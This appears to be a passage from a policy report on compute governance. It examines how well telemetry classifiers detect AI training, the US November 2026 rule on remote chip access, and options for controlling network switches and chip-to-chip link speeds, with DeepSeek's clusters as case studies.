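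A busy chip draws a lot of power whatever it is doing, so an inspector can't identify training by high power use alone. The type of calculation doesn't provide a simple test either. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 setups that involved no training had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to use patterns over time.

The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw, how regularly it rises and falls, and how quickly the memory fills up. They labeled these statistics with the correct type of work and used them to train a random forest, in which many decision trees (400 in this case) vote on the answer. The version they propose for real use has two forests. The first separates machine learning from other work, and the second separates training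 from other machine learning. The second forest uses how the readings change over time rather than the absolute levels of power and memory use, which differ from chip to chip.

### How well it did

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Six were datacenter chips, from the A100 to the B200, and three were consumer chips, including one in a laptop. The chips were training models in 867 of the runs and running finished models in 352. In the other 185, they were idle or doing other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The largest model in the training runs had 70 billion parameters. The runs took about 65 hours in total, averaging less than three minutes each, so they were short samples of work that can go on for months.

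The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly in runs it hadn't learned from. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

The classifier also worked on chip models that weren't in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it scored above 99% every time, and 100% on all three consumer chips. However, a classifier trained on only one consumer chip did badly on datacenter chips, often scoring below 50%. The results on consumer chips suggest that inspectors could also detect training in a hall full of gaming cards, since the cards have the same counters as AI chips and training leaves a recognisable pattern in the readings.

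Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the runs with the most difficult disguises, which were of kinds it had not been trained on.

The average for unfamiliar disguises was much better, at 92.2%, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. This last figure may be the most relevant, since large training runs always use many chips. But the biggest setup in the study was eight chips in a single machine, and nobody has shown that the result holds for thousands of chips in many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, though low-communication training weakens that argument somewhat.

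### Cooperative tests and dishonest operators

Policy papers often cite an earlier result of 95% accuracy at identifying AI training across ten types of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that this result came from classifiers trained on records such as those of the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system. The classifiers used power use and network traffic across the cluster, along with processor and memory activity in each machine. The people using the Supercloud had no reason to hide what they were doing.

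The 95% and 98.2% results come from studies that used different data and asked slightly different questions, so they don't show that the method is improving. The 98.2% includes disguised runs, but the classifier had already learned from other examples of the same disguises, so it doesn't show that the method is nearly perfect. A developer could choose the disguise and would presumably choose one that worked, so the lowest detection rates are a better guide than the average to what an inspector could rely on.

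The non-training work in a test is also less varied than the work in a real datacenter. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge leaving out some common kinds, including services that answer many users at once and large data-processing jobs. If any of these look like training, the false alarm rate in a real datacenter would be higher than 3.06%.

All these figures also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can usually trust them because it controls the machines its customers rent, but a company that owns its datacenter could send inspectors false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, the hardware would need a source of readings that the owner can't alter, a digital signature on everything it sends, and protection against anyone replacing the monitoring software. Nvidia designed today's counters for finding faults, so they have none of these protections. Gaming cards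 would need the same protections, and their makers have even less reason to add them.

An ordinary electricity meter might provide a partial check on the power that chips report. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the power that the computer's chip reported. During ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Inspectors could make the same comparison for a rack or a whole building, and a large mismatch would be a reason to look more closely.

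### How many innocent sites would be flagged

Suppose inspectors use the classifier to judge 1,000 innocent datacenters once each. At a false alarm rate of 3.06%, they would flag about 31. If there were also ten guilty sites and none had disguised its training, inspectors would flag nearly all ten, so about a quarter of the flagged sites would be guilty. If the guilty sites disguised their training so that the classifier detected it only 43% of the time, inspectors would catch about four of the ten. They would still have 31 innocent sites to visit, and only about one in eight flagged sites would be guilty.

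In the study, more than 97% of the windows that the classifier flagged came from training. That figure depends on how common training is, and 62% of the runs in the study were training runs. If training is rarer among the sites that inspectors check, a larger share of the flags will be false.

The example also understates the false alarms by treating a site as a single test, when the 3.06% applies to a 30-second window on one machine. A day contains 2,880 windows, so a machine that never trained anything would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone. Taking the majority result over an hour would remove almost all the errors if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a program that looks like training in one window is likely to look like training in the next.

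Most training is also legal, so inspectors would want to know how much of it a site has done. The 5,000-chip site from the previous section would need about 7 million chip-hours to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors could add up the chip-hours that the classifier labels as training and act only when the total is near that number. But the total would also include other work mislabeled as training. A site with 26,000 H100s that only ran finished models would accumulate about 7 million mislabeled chip-hours in a year.

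A better test would be whether thousands of chips appear to be training at the same time for weeks. A large training run in one place would almost always produce that pattern, and scattered errors rarely would.

### When several operators each see a part

Compute structuring, the splitting of a run among several cloud providers, doesn't make any one chip harder to classify, because every chip still has to compute weight updates. If ten providers each host a tenth of the 7 million chip-hours, each sees a customer using 500 chips for 58 days, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Each provider could correctly report a training run that would be legal on its own.

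So the providers, or a regulator, would have to pool their records. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Seferis and Fist, who argue that splitting a run across providers is detectable if each provider can reliably tell what its own chips are doing. That condition is demanding. If each provider had only a 43% chance of recognising its part, the pooled records would show about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on average, less than half the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classification becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

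Counting chip-hours avoids some of this difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In the example, a warning at 5% would go off at all ten providers. Somebody would still have to notice that the ten customers were the same company, which might have used a different subsidiary with each provider.

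### How ready the methods are

The same survey, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" methods still need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The lowest level, "speculative", covers ideas with no clear path to a working system. Where published sources disagreed about a method, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The table shows five of the monitoring methods.

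| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers, and privately owned chips don't appear |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against disguised work | Little testing against evasion |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | A rejected customer can go to other providers |
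| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Providers' records get the top rating because companies already keep them for billing and detecting fraud. They show how many chips a customer used, what type they were, how long the customer used them and what kind of network connected them. They may be more useful than any classifier for a run on rented chips.

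The rating for power monitoring seems generous. Training produces a high and steady load, and BLOOM, an open language model, drew about 150 kW on average while it was being trained. But climate models and molecular simulations can also run steadily for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Until there is one, an inspector can't do the calculation for 1,000 sites with power data alone.

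Ansari published the ratings in April 2026 and noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari have since begun such tests. Their results for the software fit the "near-term" rating for disguised work reasonably well, but the protected hardware needed to make the readings trustworthy is further away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations, which need similar protection, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be four more years before enough of them are in use.

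### The American rule on rented chips

A rule based on who the customer is can avoid some of these problems, and the United States introduced one in November 2026. US export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but let them rent the same chips abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the government had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled datacenters across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

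The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they are for a datacenter that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

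A datacenter that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Datacenters that already served them have 90 days to get one, until mid-February 2027. Separately, most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

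Operators therefore have to find out who owns their customers. The Bureau requires "robust due diligence", including into direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A customer's address isn't enough, because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Beijing. The rule also covers indirect access to computing power, so an operator that rents chips to another cloud company has reason to ask who that company's customers are.

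### What counts as significant

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, gives the definition of "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, about an earlier rule, implies the same TPP per chip by equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

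That limit is low by the standards of AI training. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 760 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. They would also need less than 1 MW, far too little to spot from a satellite, so enforcement will depend on sales and customer records.

The limit applies to a single datacenter or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator can't stay under the limit just by dividing its chips among connected buildings. It is less clear whether the definition covers unrelated operators that share only a customer, the case in which a split training run is hard to detect.

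### Why the recommender exception depends on use

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. The Bureau says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security.

An operator can establish from company records that a customer's parent is Chinese. To know whether this exception applies, it must also know what the customer is using the chips for, which a rule about customers would otherwise make unnecessary. ByteDance, for example, runs social media apps and also develops language models, so it could use the same rented chips for either.

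A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's wouldn't settle this. It separates training from other work, but a recommender also has to be trained, and the classifier has no category for it. The rule also covers more than training, because the Bureau is concerned about Chinese companies running advanced models too. A different classifier might be able to tell recommenders from language models, but neither of the tests described here tried to do so. For now, operators will probably have to rely on contracts and on what customers tell them, or ask to see the software, an intrusion that telemetry was supposed to avoid.

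### Supporters and industry

The government argues that renting a chip gives a company much the same benefit as owning it. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says the rule will stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Bureau also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of blocking measures against Megaspeed that his own department and others had sought for months.

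Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump to keep the controls loose, arguing that American companies competing abroad help hold back Chinese rivals. Morrison Foerster raises narrower objections. It calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", and suggests that companies comment on the size of the limit and on how the Bureau adds up linked datacenters. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest, which would make it easier to see how much computing those customers use.

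The industry began to react before anyone had tested the rule in practice. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Some datacenter operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues also point out a gap in the rule, which still allows Chinese companies to build datacenters inside the United States and use them from abroad.

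## Controlling network switches, tested on a cluster DeepSeek built

The official summary of the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists chips, datacenters and chip factories, but not the switches that join chips into a cluster. Shavit's second alternative would regulate those switches, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes the idea in only half a sentence. Shavit doesn't say how much capacity a switch would need before it was regulated, or what buyers and sellers would have to do.

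Nobody seems to have published a fuller proposal for controlling switch sales. In 2023, though, the US Commerce Department asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train dangerous models, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that US export controls are based on the assumption that somebody can stop restricted buyers from combining many weaker chips, but the controls provide no way to do so.

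The closest detailed scheme, by Scher and Thiergart, restricts the network at sites that inspectors already know about. Operators would arrange their chips in pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and only 1 Mbit/s between a pod and anything outside it. A finished model can answer questions over such a connection because text takes up very little data, but the connection is too slow for training. In their example, training Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would require each pod to send about 131 GB of updates per second, while running it requires only about 85 KB per second. Even if low-communication training cut the traffic 10,000-fold, training at 1 Mbit/s would be about 100 times too slow.

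That margin looks safe for now. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them about 73-fold, which together cut traffic roughly 2,200-fold. The practical difficulties are bigger. Loading Llama 3.1 into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a fast setting that operators could use every couple of days, on camera. Inspectors might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage to block radio signals, because a hidden link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training. Scher and Thiergart still rate the scheme as highly feasible, with less than two years of development.

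*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different network device, which would record a cluster's traffic so that both sides could verify it later. The paper does not address undeclared hardware. Both schemes work only if inspectors have already found the building.

### Ten thousand chips on slower links

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has a cluster quite close to the kind Shavit had in mind. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, which dates from 2021 and has about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary slot. In Nvidia's standard server, the DGX-A100, all eight chips can exchange data at 600 GB/s.

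Fire-Flyer 2 has about 1,250 servers, each with eight chips and a single 200 Gbit/s network connection. Each chip's share of that connection is about 3 GB/s in each direction, a tenth of what a gaming card's slot can carry, so the connection would be the bottleneck in a cluster of gaming cards with this layout. Each chip's share is still 250 times as fast as a 100 Mbit/s internet connection.

The table compares the cluster with one of the same size built from Nvidia's standard servers. The prices are relative.

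| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per server | One at 200 Gbit/s | Nine at 200 Gbit/s |
| Switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of the network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Price of the servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| 16-bit operations per chip, per second | 220 trillion | 263 trillion |

In a test of matrix multiplication on the chips, DeepSeek got about 83% of the speed for half the price. The test didn't include time spent waiting for the network.

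DeepSeek had to write much of its own software to make the slower network usable. Its program for averaging updates, HFReduce, sends the updates from a server's eight chips to the server's ordinary processor, which adds them up so that only the sum has to cross the network. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's standard software. The engineers had expected about 12 GB/s, but two of the eight chips shared a port on the processor, which became a bottleneck. Anyone who copies the design with gaming cards will probably run into similar unexpected problems.

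The training results are good but cover only part of the cluster. Going from 64 chips to 512 cut the time per step for a 13-billion-parameter model from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. An and colleagues call this 91% efficiency, but eight times the chips gave only 6.6 times the speed, which is 82%. Relative to a run on 40 chips, a 16-billion-parameter model ran at 93% efficiency on 320 chips and 76% on 640. The language-model tests used at most 640 chips, so it is unclear how well one model would train on all 10,000.

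Fire-Flyer 2 is also an imperfect stand-in for a datacenter full of gaming cards. Its A100s are AI chips, so a chip directory would list them and a switch rule would add little. DeepSeek later installed NVLink bridges, which connect the chips in pairs at 600 GB/s, to make tensor parallelism more efficient. The cluster's network is the more useful part of the test, because a developer could connect servers of gaming cards in the same way.

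A cluster of this size, with 10,000 A100s, would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months. This assumes the chips run at 40% of Nvidia's rated speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The servers would draw about 3 MW, far too little to stand out in a satellite image, so investigators would need some other clue, such as a purchase of switches.

### How switches stack

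A switch with 40 ports can join 40 machines. To connect more, engineers arrange switches in layers, a layout called a fat tree. Each switch in the bottom layer uses half of its ports for machines and the other half for links to the top layer. Each top switch has one link to every bottom switch.

If every switch has *k* ports, a top switch can connect to *k* bottom switches, each of which serves *k*/2 machines. Two layers therefore serve *k*²/2 machines. This takes *k* bottom switches and *k*/2 top switches, or 3*k*/2 in total.

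A third layer of switches lets the network serve many more machines. Engineers build *k* blocks, each with *k*/2 bottom switches and *k*/2 middle switches, and each block serves *k*²/4 machines. Another *k*²/4 switches at the top join the blocks. In total, 5*k*²/4 switches serve *k*³/4 machines.

| Ports per switch | Layers | Machines | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 800 | 60 |
| 40 | 3 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
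| 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 96 |
| 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 5,120 |

The first row matches DeepSeek's design, which uses 40-port switches. An and colleagues say that two layers of these switches, with 40 at the bottom and 20 at the top, can connect up to 800 machines.

Fire-Flyer 2 needs more than 800 connections, but DeepSeek avoided a third layer by building two zones of 60 switches each. Each zone has about 600 of the chip servers, and nearly 200 storage servers connect to both. A small number of links join the zones, presumably through the other two of the cluster's 122 switches. DeepSeek's scheduling software allows only one computing task at a time to span both zones, and limits communication between them to one pair of servers.

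The formulas also show why the standard design needs so many more switches. Three layers of 40-port switches need one switch for every eight connections, so 1,600 connections need 200 switches, the same number An and colleagues give for the three-layer version they rejected. The DGX cluster has 10,000 connections, one for each chip, so it would need 1,250 switches by the formula, though An and colleagues count 1,320. DeepSeek saved most of the switches by having eight chips share a connection.

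Gaming cards could share connections in the same way. The 30,000 cards needed to match 5,000 H100s would fill 3,750 servers. These could be connected in two zones using 192 64-port switches, plus a few to join the zones. An investigator would look for an order of about that many switches.

### Where to set the limit

A switch rule with a threshold based on total capacity, the obvious measure, could miss Fire-Flyer 2. The cluster's switches have 40 ports at 200 Gbit/s each, or 8 Tbit/s in total, which is small by current standards. Broadcom's *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) lists two of the company's switch chips, the Tomahawk 5 at 51.2 Tbit/s and the Tomahawk 6 at 102.4 Tbit/s. A threshold of 50 Tbit/s would cover both chips but none of Fire-Flyer 2's switches.

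With newer switches, a developer could also place a much smaller order, which would look less suspicious. A 102.4 Tbit/s switch could have 512 ports at 200 Gbit/s. Seven such switches in the bottom layer of the network and four in the top layer would provide all 1,600 connections of Fire-Flyer 2, so a developer could replace 122 switches with 11. Broadcom offers a 102.4 Tbit/s switch, the Tomahawk 6, for clusters of 100,000 to one million processors, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025). An order for 11 switches would hardly stand out among orders for clusters of that size.

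If the threshold were low enough to cover Fire-Flyer 2's switches, a developer could use more switches with fewer ports. A three-layer network of 20-port switches would need about 400 of them for the same 1,600 connections. Even if each cost as much as one of DeepSeek's, the cluster's total price would rise by only about 7%, because the network was 3% of the original price. That increase is unlikely to deter a determined state. Scher and Thiergart say verification has to account for violators who would spend more than a model's original training cost if they could do it secretly. A limit on each port's speed has a similar weakness, since a server can use several slower ports at once.

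Low-communication training makes the threshold even harder to set. The compressed exchange of 0.93 GB takes 75 seconds at 100 Mbit/s but less than a second at 10 Gbit/s, a speed that small businesses can easily buy. The cards within each group still need faster links, because together they have to hold a complete copy of the model. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 TB of memory, or 47 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Allowing some room for intermediate results, the group needs seven or eight servers, which one eight-port switch can connect. Any threshold that covered such a switch would also cover a large part of the world's ordinary network equipment.

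### Who makes switches and who buys them

Few companies design the chips inside the fastest switches. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* names six: Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia, Marvell, Xsight Labs and Huawei. Regulators enforcing a rule on these designers would have few companies to supervise.

Sales of finished switches are also fairly concentrated. Nvidia and Celestica, a contract manufacturer, made nearly half of the sales of Ethernet switches for AI clusters in 2025 (Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric*, 2026). Celestica led in the first quarter of 2026 (Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound*, 2026). Arista would have been close behind if its deferred revenue had counted, and Cisco was fourth (Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group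 Report*).

The market's move from InfiniBand to Ethernet makes switches harder to control. InfiniBand mostly connects supercomputers and AI clusters, so an unexpected order for it would be a useful clue. An Ethernet order would be a weaker clue because offices, telephone companies and ordinary datacenters use Ethernet too. DeepSeek chose InfiniBand because the Ethernet alternatives were less mature at the time, but Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025 and about two-thirds in early 2026. Converge Digest notes that xAI's Colossus, a very large cluster of Nvidia chips, uses Ethernet.

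Sales figures are easier to find in dollars than in numbers of switches. Dell'Oro Group (2025) puts sales of all Ethernet datacenter switches at more than $8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At an average price of $50,000, that would be more than 160,000 switches, and DeepSeek's 122 would be less than 0.1% of them. The price is a guess, but the share would be tiny at any plausible price. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* gives Celestica's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $4.7 billion and Nvidia's for its own second quarter as $96 billion, but we can't work out the number of switches from these totals because they include much besides switches.

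Much of the demand is for ordinary computing. Dell'Oro Group attributes most of the growth in 2025 to AI clusters but says that sales were also strong for front-end networks, which connect servers to users and other systems. AI's share is likely to rise. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030* (2026) forecasts yearly spending so high that a small secret cluster would be even harder to notice. However, many of the largest orders come from familiar companies. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) mentions Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI. Investigators could set those orders aside and concentrate on less familiar buyers.

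China has its own supplier in Huawei, which was one of the three leading sellers of Ethernet switches for AI clusters in 2024, along with Celestica and Nvidia. The Next Platform expected Huawei to be the last of the six designers to reach 102.4 Tbit/s, partly because its chip division has had to rely on Chinese factories since 2020. There is little public evidence of how much progress Huawei or other Chinese makers had made by late 2026. Huawei could probably still supply a cluster like Fire-Flyer 2, because the cluster needs only 8 Tbit/s per switch and Huawei was already a leading seller of AI switches in 2024.

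### How export rules classify switches

American law already has a control that resembles Shavit's idea. *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR, 2026), the government's list of items that may need an export licence, has three entries that might cover a datacenter switch. The table gives them as of August 2026.

| Entry | What it covers | Speed limit | Reason for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A003.g | Equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links | Over 2.0 GB/s per link, one way | National security, anti-terrorism |
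| 4A994.j | Equipment "specially designed" to connect computers externally | Over 80 MB/s | Anti-terrorism |
| 5A991.c.10 | Packet switches, circuit switches and routers | Over 33 Mbit/s for common network connections | Anti-terrorism |

The reason for control determines which countries an exporter needs a licence for. The national security control on 4A003.g applies to China. Anti-terrorism controls cover only a few countries, so exporters can normally send a switch under either of the other entries to China without a licence, unless a separate rule about the buyer or the use applies.

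Each port on DeepSeek's switches carries 25 GB/s in each direction, more than 12 times the limit in 4A003.g, so the speed limit would cover a switch like that. But 25 Gbit/s ports, which are common on ordinary servers, also exceed the limit, so speed alone doesn't distinguish AI equipment from other equipment.

Classification therefore depends heavily on the words "specially designed". The maker of a general-purpose Ethernet switch can argue that the switch was designed to move data of any kind, which would put it under 5A991 with other packet switches. A note in the list adds that computer equipment with local network functions must also be checked against the telecommunications category. The general-purpose argument is harder to make for a product like Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra. In its announcement, carried in insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk Ultra Ethernet Switch for HPC and AI* (2025),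 Broadcom says it built the chip from the ground up for supercomputing and tightly coupled AI clusters.

Such a test is a poor basis for detecting clusters. Two switches with the same ports could fall under different entries because their makers had different customers in mind, even though either could connect the same gaming cards. Broadcom promotes its Tomahawk 5 Ethernet switch chip as proven in the largest AI clusters, but other datacenters can use it too.

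Two of the three entries allow most exports to China without a licence, and the third depends on the purpose of the design. They don't support The Next Platform's broad claim that the United States has put export controls on switch chips as it has on AI chips.

3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reports that the Trump administration was considering export rules for networking hardware as well as AI chips. This is weak evidence, and the plan may have been dropped, because Fudan University describes a March 2026 draft rule on AI chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew before issuing it.

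Under another American plan, the Federal Communications Commission wants to ban imports of Chinese-made optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. The ban would restrict which parts American datacenters can buy, but it wouldn't help anyone find a hidden cluster.

### Licences, registries and reports

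An export licence requirement would let a government block a suspicious sale before the switches left the country. It would not cover domestic sales, so an American developer could buy from an American maker without applying. A Chinese developer could buy from Huawei instead. Officials would also have to review many applications from ordinary buyers, and each application would describe a single order, which might be only part of a cluster.

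A sales registry would cover domestic buyers too. It could work like Shavit's directory of AI chips, with makers recording the first owner of each switch and owners recording any resale. Because so few companies design switch chips, the records could start with the chip and follow it through the manufacturer to the final buyer. Buyers wouldn't have to wait for permission, so the burden on ordinary customers would be fairly small. But the registry would miss equipment already in use, so a developer copying a network from 2021 could look for second-hand switches.

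The registry would be most useful alongside the directory of AI chips. A company that bought 100 large switches but no AI chips might be connecting some other kind of processor. Most such companies would be innocent, though, because they would usually be running ordinary servers. Investigators could narrow the list with electricity records or large orders for gaming cards.

Reporting by buyers can cover the whole network. A rule could require anyone who connects more than a certain number of machines to report the cluster, however many switches they use. This would close the loophole of stacking smaller switches. A developer with something to hide presumably wouldn't report, but failing to report would itself be a breach, as with a register of datacenters.

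These forms can be combined. Under the November 2026 rule on chips, exporters can file reports instead of getting a licence for some sales to American companies, as Morrison Foerster explains. A switch rule could similarly let registered buyers skip the licence if sellers reported what they bought. For detection, a registry combined with reports on whole clusters looks more useful than a licence, because most innocent buyers could carry on as before while investigators got a record of them all.

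### Networks without packet switches

A developer could avoid buying switches by cabling machines directly to one another. In a ring, each machine connects to two neighbours. In a torus, the machines form a grid in which each connects to four neighbours, with those at the edges connecting to the opposite edge. The machines relay the data themselves, so the network needs only cables and network cards.

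This layout suits the two methods that look feasible on slow-link hardware. For example, a developer could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1,250 servers arranged in 50 rows of 25. Each row holds one copy of the model, split into 25 stages by pipeline parallelism, and each server passes its results to the next one in the row. Each column holds the 50 copies of one stage, which average their updates around a ring. Each server has 5.6 GB of updates to average, which takes about 0.44 seconds over 200 Gbit/s links according to the ring formula. At the speeds DeepSeek achieved in practice, it might take a second or two, which is tolerable for a training step that lasts several seconds.

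A torus is less convenient than a switched network. Data for a distant server may have to cross up to 37 links, and one broken server interrupts both a row and a column. DeepSeek runs many different jobs on its cluster and needs to move them around freely, but a developer who only wanted to complete one secret training run might put up with the inconvenience.

Optical circuit switches, another option, steer light from one fibre to another without reading the data, so a limit on the packets or bits a switch can process doesn't fit them well. An and colleagues note that Google's AI chips use reconfigurable optical networks, so the approach works in large AI systems. The Commerce Control List puts optical switching in 5A991, the same lightly controlled entry as ordinary packet switches.

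The stricter entry, 4A003.g, probably wouldn't cover the torus either, because it excludes passive connecting equipment and "network access controllers", which seem to include the cables and network cards. A government could extend the rule to fast network cards. The 1,250 servers would need 2,500 two-port cards, and that order would be easier to notice than one for 11 large switches. But ordinary servers have network cards too, so there would be even more innocent buyers.

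When developers spread chips over many sites, they use little equipment that even the strictest switch rule would cover. A participant in Covenant-72B needed only one server. A site with a few dozen gaming cards would need a switch with perhaps five or six ports, which a buyer could get from an ordinary computer shop.

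## US limits on chip-to-chip speed and the fixed-pod proposal

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of AI chips to China based partly on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon redesigned two chips to fall below the speed threshold. The bureau dropped this test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it also asked the public about a different kind of limit. That limit would let a small group of chips exchange data freely but slow their traffic with everything outside the group.

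### The 600 GB/s test

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds. It had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that the Bureau later turned into total processing performance (TPP), the unit in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions.

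The link-speed test kept the rule narrow by excluding gaming cards, which were becoming powerful enough to meet the processing-power threshold. The RTX 4090's 64 GB/s was far below the link-speed threshold. The rule didn't cover switches either, although even the 2021 switches in DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 carry 1,000 GB/s. When a commenter asked about parts for a switch that met the chip thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had never meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment.

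Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022 Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially the same chip with its links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in March 2023, with links of 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. Both kept the computing power that matters for AI. (The H800 lost most of its speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations but language models don't.)

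### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model trained on the slower chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training used 2,048 H800s and took 2.788 million chip-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days, and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about half the figure for Apertus and a third of the European threshold.

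V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers send each token to only a few of many small sub-networks ("experts"). In most layers of V3, each token goes to eight of 256 experts. The experts are spread across different chips, so tokens must travel between chips at nearly every layer. DeepSeek found that, without special measures, this exchange took about as long as the computation.

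The engineers first avoided the heaviest traffic by not using tensor parallelism. They saved enough memory in other ways to split the model into 16 pipeline stages, with the experts in each stage spread over 64 chips in eight servers. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server, then traveled over the faster links inside that server to the right chips.

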